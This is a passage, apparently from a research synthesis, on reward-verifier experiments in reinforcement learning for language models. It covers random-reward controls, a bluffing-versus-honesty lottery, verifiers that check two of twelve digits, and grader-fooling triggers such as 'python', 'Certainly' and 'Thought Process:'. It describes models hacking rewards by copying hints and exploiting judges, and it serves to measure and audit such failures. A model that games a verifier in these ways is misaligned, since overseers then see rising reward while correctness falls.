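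For example, Qwen2.5-Math came to use code more often in both arms. Before training, its responses with code were right more than twice as often as those without, so rewarding correct answers directly reinforces the use of code. Random rewards are equally likely for both styles, so code must have spread in that arm for a different reason, perhaps clipping. Code also spread much faster with true rewards, so most of the switch in the true-reward arm had happened before the slower process could have had much effect.

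Removing a suspected cause from the true-reward arm is the way to measure its contribution there. The following gains are invented.

| Rewards | With clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| True | 30 | 29 |
| Random | 20 | 0 |

Clipping alone produces a gain of 20 points here, but removing it lowers the true-reward arm's gain by only one point, from 30 to 29. If that arm had gained only 10 points without clipping, clipping would have been responsible for 20 of its 30 points. The left-hand column would be the same in both cases, so an experimenter who ran only the standard two arms couldn't tell them apart. This is another reason to include a true-reward run when repeating the experiment without clipping.

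The combined gain from two causes also doesn't have to equal the sum of their separate gains. Sagtani and Garg measured this with worked answers and GRPO on the tasks with unfamiliar wording.

| Training | Gain over the base model |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 3.0 |
| Worked answers alone | 51.5 |
| Worked answers, then GRPO | 51.8 |

The separate gains add up to 54.5 points, but the combination gained only 51.8. GRPO's share of that total is 5.8% if measured by what it gained on its own, and 0.6% if measured by what it added at the end. The exact figures are uncertain because there was only one training seed, but they show why a single percentage can't describe the contribution of a cause whose effect depends on what else has happened.

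Part of the reason is that scores have a ceiling. After training on worked answers, the model could gain at most 14.5 more points, compared with 66.0 at the start. GRPO gained about 2% of the 14.5 points and about 5% of the 66.0, so the ceiling doesn't explain everything. Sagtani and Garg suggest that the remaining mistakes were too consistent for GRPO to learn from. On 89 of the 163 tasks that the trained model hadn't fully solved, its three sampled answers all got the same score, so many groups may have produced no update.

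The 74% figure also depends on the training step and the base model's prompt. At step 150, random rewards had raised Qwen2.5-Math's score by 15.6 points and true rewards by 28.8, a ratio of 54%. The ratio reached 74% only at step 300. Changing the base model's prompt has a larger effect. With the Lorem ipsum prompt, which gave the highest starting score, the gains are 2.0 and 9.7 points and the ratio is 21%. The trained models are the same in both calculations, so the ratio can't be the share of their improvement that a particular cause produced.

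The gain in the random-reward arm is still worth reporting because it describes the starting model. Mao and colleagues use it to study reachability, the highest expected score that any permitted training procedure can reach from that model within a fixed budget. If the permitted procedures give no feedback about correctness, the average final score of a random-reward arm is a lower bound on reachability, since another permitted procedure might do better. The best run's score is not such a bound, because reachability is an expected score and one lucky run can exceed it. Mao and colleagues often use best runs to illustrate differences between checkpoints, so readers should look for the means beside them.

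### How the two arms come to train on different answers

Both arms sample their first rollouts from the same model. After one update the models differ, and each arm trains on answers that the other arm's model might never have generated. By the end of a run, the true-reward arm has usually trained on correct solutions more often, so the arms differ in their training data as well as their rewards.

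Schulz's yoked experiment found a large difference between two arms that received identical rewards. Across eight pairs, the copies whose rewards depended on their choices gave the rewarded answer, "B, then A", in 4,039 of 4,096 plays (99%). Their yoked twins, whose rewards did not depend on their own choices, gave it in 634 (15%).

Schulz had already trained the starting model to answer "B, then A", so the gap reflects a habit that the first group kept and the second lost, rather than an answer that only the first group learned. The yoked copies and their twins had equal rewards but very different experience. To avoid the penalty for choosing B first, the yoked copies moved to "A, then A" in 2,369 plays, compared with 23 for their twins.

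The true-minus-random difference still estimates the effect of changing the reward, because the later differences in rollouts are part of that effect. But we can't tell from this difference how much of the gain came from rewarding right answers directly and how much came from practising on the better answers that followed.

Schulz tried to separate the effect of practice from the effect of reward by measuring how quickly each copy later learned a new task. One set of copies trained on the answers that the successful copies had written, without the rewards. These copies gained 3.35 points more on the new task than copies that had done no reward learning, while the successful copies gained 3.81 points more than that same baseline. Practice alone therefore reproduced 88% of the benefit.

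Schulz's other experiment, which fixed both copies' answers in advance, shows that rewards which follow the answers matter for more than the remaining 12%. In all 16 pairs, the copy whose rewards followed its answers gained more on a new task, by 8.67 points on average. The new tasks differed between the experiments, so the sizes of the effects aren't comparable. Even so, practice could help without these rewards, and the rewards could also help when both copies had the same practice. Schulz leaves open whether the rewards have to follow the answers or whether any training that pushes consistently in one direction would have the same effect.

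An RLVR experimenter can make a similar comparison by saving the true-reward arm's rollouts and training two new copies of the base model on them. One copy gets the true rewards and the other gets the same rewards shuffled within each group. Any difference between the copies comes from which rewards are paired with which answers. But this result applies to training on stored rollouts, and a model that generates its own rollouts during training may behave differently.

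The first yoked experiment also shows that comparing only final scores can miss a difference. After 16 updates on the new task, both groups were close to the maximum and performed equally well. Schulz averaged scores over the whole learning curve and found an advantage of 4.02 points. If both arms of an RLVR experiment approach the maximum, the experimenter should likewise compare their scores at several steps fixed in advance.

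### A lottery that starts with equal pay

Bottman and Oblomkov's lottery randomizes only one part of the reward. Their model judged whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. When it didn't follow, the model could honestly answer "no" and list everything that did, or it could bluff by answering "yes" without a valid proof. A bluff always earned 0.6. In the checked arm, an honest answer earned a larger reward only if its list was valid. In the lottery arm, an honest answer earned that larger reward at random, with a probability equal to the starting model's rate of valid lists.

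In the main comparison, an honest answer with a valid list earned 0.737 in the checked arm. In the lottery arm, any honest answer had a 77% chance of earning that amount, whether or not its list was valid. The starting model wrote valid lists 77% of the time, so honest answers initially averaged about 0.57 in both arms, slightly less than bluffing. In the checked arm, honesty would earn more than bluffing once the model learned to write valid lists 81% of the time. Bluffing would always earn more in the lottery arm, because better lists would not raise the reward.

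Bottman and Oblomkov trained four runs in each arm for 160 steps and measured honesty as the share of false statements to which the model answered "no". In all four checked runs, honesty first fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. By the end, 86% to 87% of their lists were valid. In all four lottery runs, honesty fell to 1% or less.

Bottman and Oblomkov also tried a harder version, with longer proofs and a model whose lists were valid only 66% of the time. The three checked runs fell to between 4% and 15% by step 40 and ended at 20% to 47%, while the three lottery runs ended at 0% to 0.2%. This difference would not appear in a table of survivors, because none of the six runs reached the 60% required to count as surviving. If the reward made no difference, all three checked runs would finish above all three lottery runs only one time in 20. Bottman and Oblomkov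 had recorded a prediction that the checked runs would probably not survive but would stay above the lottery runs.

The same checker's effect varied widely with the rewards. The table gives the first model's final honesty. The reward ratio is the starting model's expected reward for an honest answer divided by the reward for a bluff.

| Pay ratio | Checked runs | Lottery runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% | 0% |
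| 0.93 | 35% and 76% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 68% to 85% | 0% to 1% |
| 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

At a ratio of 0.80, the model stopped giving honest answers before the checker improved its lists. At 3.00, honest answers received so much more reward than bluffs that the model stayed honest without the checker's help. An experimenter who tried only one of these ratios would have found no difference between the arms and might have thought the checker useless.

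At a ratio of 3.00, the model was fully honest in both runs, but 87% of its lists were valid at the end of the checked run, against 77% in the lottery run. The checker had improved the model's work. Whether the arms differ can therefore depend on which outcome the experimenter measures.

The share of valid lists could also rise through selection, if the model learned to attempt only the easier problems. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov sampled the starting model 16 times on each of 1,000 training problems. At a ratio of 0.95, 89.8% of the checked runs' lists were valid at the end of training. The starting model's rate was 78.4% on the problems those runs attempted and 77.3% on all 1,000. So about 11 points of the rise came from improvement and about one from selection. The same calculation would work for any RLVR experiment where the model can decline to answer.

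The lottery design isolates the effect of making reward depend on whether the list is valid, given these particular reward values. An ordinary coin-flip arm couldn't isolate this effect, because it would also have removed the fixed reward for bluffing and the higher reward for a correct "no". Because the lottery kept those rewards, it doesn't test whether the model can improve without any information. It still rewarded "no" only when "no" was correct, which gave the model a lot of information about the correct answer.

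The two arms also have the same average reward only at the start. By the end of the runs at 0.95, an honest answer received an average reward of about 0.64 in the checked arm and still 0.57 in the lottery arm. The recovery of honesty could therefore come from the higher average reward, and the better lists may have mattered only because they raised it. A lottery whose chance of giving a reward rose in step with the checked arm's success rate would test whether the better lists matter in any other way. According to Bottman and Oblomkov's theory, honesty depends on how the average reward for an honest answer compares with the reward for a bluff, so such a lottery should restore honesty without improving the lists.

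The exact break-even point may not carry over to other experiments. Bottman and Oblomkov left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They calculate that including it would lower the break-even ratio from 1 to about 0.77 for their model, but they didn't test this in training. All their lottery runs also started from versions of a single 3-billion-parameter model and used artificial logic problems.

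## Testing the verifier, which the random arm does not do

Suppose both scores rise in the true-reward arm and stay flat in the random-reward arm, as in the first row of the outcome table. The verifier's rewards must then carry information that the model can use, but that information may not be about correctness. For example, if a verifier rewarded answers with an even number of words, a model trained on those rewards could learn to write such answers, while a model trained on random rewards could not. If the same verifier also did the scoring, the first model's score would rise even if its answers were no more correct.

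Format-only rewards are a familiar example. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, the model trained on format alone came close to the maximum reward, but its accuracy improved less than a third as much as it did with exact-answer rewards. Compared with a coin-flip arm, its reward curve would still look like strong evidence that the verifier works.

### A verifier that checks two digits out of twelve

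Moya and colleagues built a small task in which a faulty verifier does much more harm. Each prompt contains six digits, each a 1 or a 2, and a rule that replaces each digit with a pair. If 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, then 122112 becomes 122121121221. An answer is correct only if all 12 digits are right, but the verifier checks only the last two. Each prompt also includes a hint that ends in the right pair but has a mistake earlier, so the model can earn the reward by copying the hint.

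The group first trained Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the verifier rejects. They then ran GRPO from that checkpoint five times, for 20 steps each, and tested the resulting models on 32 new prompts. The verifier's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of fully correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Both changes occurred in all five runs. With a different starting mixture, acceptance rose from 80.5% to 98.8% and correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

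There was no random-reward arm, but 20 steps of training on coin-flip rewards would probably have changed little. In the table, such an arm is assumed to have stayed at its starting scores.

| Score on new prompts | Random-reward arm (assumed) | True-reward arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 69.5% | 99.4% | 29.9 |
| Fully correct | 30.5% | 2.2% | −28.3 |

An experimenter who used the verifier for the held-out test would report a 30-point gain from a run that had almost destroyed the model's ability to do the task. The example is artificial because the group had taught the model to copy hints beforehand, so it doesn't show how often the comparison fails this badly.

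### How reward rises while correctness falls

If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q), where p is the acceptance rate and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 20% to 40%. The share of correct answers then falls from 40% to 36%, even though the reward curve rises by ten percentage points.

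The reward doesn't restrain q, because the verifier gives the same reward to a correct answer and an accepted error. Moya and colleagues work out what happens to q in a simplified model of training, with exact gradients and very small steps:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q} = p(1-p)\Big[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the directions in parameter space that make correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more likely, respectively. The last term is never negative, and for fixed directions it grows with q, so it favours accepted errors more strongly when they are already common. The first term can have either sign. It is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers.

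In simulations with a simple policy, the change in correctness during training depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. At 10%, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell while reward kept rising, so an early check would have missed the decline. At 50%, correctness fell from the beginning.

### What the training record can't reveal

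Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone cannot reveal which accepted answers are wrong, even though it includes every prompt, response and reward, and the model's parameters and gradients. In a run with verifier rewards, changing which accepted answers are actually correct leaves the run unchanged, because no training step uses that information. Their argument resembles Mao and colleagues' independence theorem, which shows that a run with coin-flip rewards doesn't depend on the verifier because no step uses it.

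If a verifier accepts the same answers in two cases, the training records have the same distribution, even if every accepted answer is correct in one case and half are wrong in the other. Any alarm that depends only on the training record therefore goes off equally often in both cases.

Two further results apply when we already know that the verifier accepts some wrong answers. Any method that judges an accepted answer using only the record will be wrong at least half the time, either if the answer is correct or if it is incorrect. No correction to the training based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. The proofs assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer and that the record contains no other feedback about correctness.

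A random-reward arm doesn't remove this limit, because its logged correctness comes from the same verifier. The missing information has to come from outside the verifier, such as from a person who recognizes a copied hint.

### Adding known amounts of noise

A random-reward arm removes all of the verifier's information at once. Experimenters can learn more by adding arms that flip a known share of the verifier's rewards. If the gain comes from the information in the rewards, it should shrink as that share rises towards 50%. If the gain comes from the algorithm or a poor starting prompt, flipping should make little difference.

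Youden's J measures how much information remains. It is the true-positive rate, the share of correct answers that earn a reward, minus the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that do. Flipping a perfect verifier's rewards at rate e gives

$$J = (1-e) - e = 1 - 2e$$

Flipping a perfect verifier's reward 10%, 30% or 50% of the time therefore gives a J of 0.8, 0.4 or 0. Flipping it 50% of the time is the random-reward arm, because the reward is then a fair coin flip regardless of the answer. If the verifier is already imperfect, flipping its reward with probability e multiplies its J by 1 − 2e.

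Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use J to predict the course of training. If w is the chance that the model gives a wrong answer, their simplest model of GRPO is

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Wrong answers die out when J is positive and take over when it is negative. At zero there is no consistent change. Noise that leaves J above zero slows learning without changing where it ends, so a J of 0.5 would require roughly twice as many steps.

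The slowdown can be worse when correct answers are rare. In this model, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers is J/σ. If the model is right half the time, flipping 10% of rewards cuts the gap by a fifth, from 2.0 to 1.6. If it is right 5% of the time, the same flips cut the gap by half, from 4.6 to 2.3. About two-thirds of the rewards then go to wrong answers, but the average update still favors correct answers because each one is much more likely to be rewarded than each wrong one.

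Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, but noisy runs didn't catch up with runs on clean rewards within the training budget. *Checking the Checkers* reports a score of 20.8 with clean rewards. At a J of 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, so J doesn't capture everything about the noise. The theory also predicts no consistent change when J is zero, but Qwen2.5-Math contradicted this by gaining 21.4 points from coin-flip rewards.

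### How much noise training can tolerate

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three tests each. They flipped every test result for whole groups of rollouts at the chosen rate. The table gives each run's best score, averaged over three to six runs. The untrained model scored 0.487.

| Groups flipped | J of the test results | Best score | Share of the clean gain |
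|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.900 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.894 | 98% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.896 | 99% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 | 95% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 | 80% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.599 | 27% |

Best scores overstate performance, but averages at two fixed late steps gave similar results. These averages were within one point of the clean runs at up to 20% noise and about two points lower at 30%. There were so few runs that larger losses can't be ruled out. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the change was −2.9 to +1.8 points.

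The bottom row isn't a true random-reward arm, even though its J is zero. Plesner and colleagues did not add noise to the penalty for responses without a code block, so the model still learned to put its code in one. Many early responses also ran out of tokens before finishing. The 11-point gain at 50% noise may therefore be largely a format effect, which a format-only arm could have measured.

Whole-group flips are also an unusually mild form of noise. If two of eight rollouts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73, and flipping the group changes this to −1.73. At a flip rate of 30%, the average advantage is 0.4 × 1.73, or 0.69, and the two correct rollouts always get the same advantage. Flipping rollouts separately disrupts the ranking within the group. At a rate of 10%, separate flips gave a best score of 0.864, compared with 0.891 for group flips, although only two runs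 used separate flips. To make the 50% arm match a fair coin, an experimenter should flip each rollout separately and remove any format term.

Smaller or different models may tolerate fewer flips. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, the one-billion-parameter model kept 99% of its gain with 10% flips, but only 61% and 83% in the two results with 30% flips. *Checking the Checkers* cites work by Lv and colleagues in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, although the J of 0.4 at that rate predicts only slower learning.

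If the gain shrinks smoothly as noise increases, that is better evidence that the gain depends on the verifier's decisions than a single random-reward arm provides, but it does not show that those decisions are right. In the digit task, adding flips would probably slow the rise in acceptance just as smoothly, and correctness might fall more slowly as a result.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

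Random flips are relatively harmless because the model can't influence them. Suppose instead that a verifier is perfect except that it accepts any answer containing the word "python", which appears in 1% of wrong answers. Its J is 0.99, higher than that of an otherwise perfect verifier with 1% random flips. If the model learns to write "python" in every answer, every wrong answer passes and J falls to zero. Every rollout then earns the same reward, so the advantages are all zero and the reward can't train the model to stop. J therefore depends on the model's current answers as well as on the verifier, so measuring it only before training can miss the problem.

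Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested triggers of this kind on arithmetic in *Delay, plateau, or collapse*. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a "python" trigger cut accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. Accepting any answer that opened with "Certainly" made accuracy level off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause such damage. The harm depended on how often the model already used the trigger and how much extra reward it brought.

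The synthesis also describes natural cases. In one, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the language model acting as judge accepted as an answer. In another, five of ten runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses. The synthesis reviews 58 studies and concludes that the harm from an error depends more on whether the model can learn to reproduce it than on how often it occurs at first.

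Zhang's study of leaky test suites shows that a verifier's persistent errors don't always ruin training. One arm trained on MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and the other on about 105 automatically generated tests per task from MBPP+, an extended version. Both arms trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps on the same 250 tasks with the same five seeds. Zhang then scored both on held-out problems using MBPP+ tests. The arm with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training but ended only 0.20 points behind on the held-out problems.

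The model doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the leaks. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Untrained models already produced most of the same characteristic wrong outputs. The model probably didn't learn to exploit the leaks because each task's tests had their own gaps, so no single trick worked across tasks. Correct programs and accepted errors in the same group also earned the same reward, so the update didn't favour the errors. Zhang tested only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and makes no claim about larger ones or much longer runs.

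Errors did become more common during training in a study of rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model marks as met or unmet. *Checking the Checkers* summarizes the study, *Reward hacking in rubric-based reinforcement learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). It compared a weak judge with a panel of leading models on medical questions and found a false-positive rate of 10.3% and a false-negative rate of 6.8%. These rates give a J of about 0.83, slightly better than a perfect verifier with 10% flips. Flips at that rate lowered the score of Plesner and colleagues' model by less than a point. Yet during training with the weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the model being trained hadn't really met grew from 39% to 65%.

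A stronger judge showed no such growth, but judges who compared whole answers without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Marking the criteria accurately doesn't help much if the criteria leave out what makes an answer good.

### Checks that bring in outside information

The easiest check is to rescore the saved held-out responses of the base model and both arms with an independent grader, keeping the evaluation settings matched. If the true-reward arm's advantage over the random arm is large under the training verifier but small or negative under the other grader, the model has probably learned something specific to the verifier. Plesner and colleagues saw a sign of this when they replaced the unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The judge's rewards kept rising while the score on real tests peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, although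 this was a single run.

The second grader has to make different mistakes from the first, and another language model may not. *Checking the Checkers* cites Kohli's comparison of nine leading judges, whose errors overlapped so much that together they were worth about two independent votes. A disagreement also doesn't show which grader is wrong. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that only 48% (interval 36% to 61%) were wrong. In other cases the extra tests rejected correct code or used inputs that the task didn't allow, or the program hit a resource limit.

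Someone therefore needs to read a sample of the accepted answers, especially answers to problems the model used to fail. This person should follow written rules and not know which arm or checkpoint each answer came from. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 80%, and the audit shows that 5% of accepted answers were wrong before training and 25% were wrong afterwards. If the verifier rejects no correct answers, the share of correct answers rose from 47.5% to 60%, a gain of 12.5 percentage points instead of 30. If a random sample of 100 accepted answers contains no errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate still extends up to 3.6%.

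Reading some rejected answers as well makes it possible to estimate J. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of answers, 10% of the accepted answers are wrong, and 5% of the rejected ones are correct.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total | Accepted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54 | 2 | 56 | 96% |
| Wrong answers | 6 | 38 | 44 | 14% |

This gives a J of about 0.83. The experimenter should repeat the estimate at the end of training, when the model's answers may be quite different.

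Audit results can also improve training. Moya and colleagues used them to push the model away from wrong answers that the verifier had accepted, and adjusted the push so that it didn't slow the rise in acceptance. In the digit task, auditing every accepted answer took about 293 checks per run and brought correctness to 97.2%. Auditing a random quarter of them took 72 checks and brought it to 95.2%.

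Before training, the experimenter can test the verifier with answers that it ought to reject, such as an empty response, a single colon, a stock opening phrase, a list of every possible answer or a copied hint. *Checking the Checkers* reports tests by Zhao and colleagues in which one judge, Llama-3-70B, accepted single symbols and stock openings as correct 80.6% of the time on average. The tests should also include correct answers in unusual forms. When given the same set of known answers rewritten in equivalent forms, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them.

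A verifier that passes these tests can still be fooled. When Li, Wu and Liu retrained a judge on the tokens that had fooled it, the average number of false positives per training run fell from 655 to 42, but a new search found tokens that fooled the retrained judge 8.75% to 31% of the time. For code, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the base model and ran both test suites on them, which can identify tasks where the verifier accepts wrong programs. On the tasks this audit flagged, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training were wrong, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

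The most direct way to test how much the verifier's errors reduce performance is to train another arm with a verifier known to be good, as in Zhang's comparison. The new arm should use the same problems, seeds and number of steps, and the good verifier should score every arm. If the new arm ends well above the ordinary true-reward arm, the original verifier's errors are reducing performance. If the two finish close together, an equivalence test can show how large a reduction is still possible. A good verifier may be too slow or expensive for the whole training pool, since it might involve expert grading or thousands of tests per program. The experimenter can then train both arms on a few hundred problems, though errors that the model learns only over a long run may not appear.
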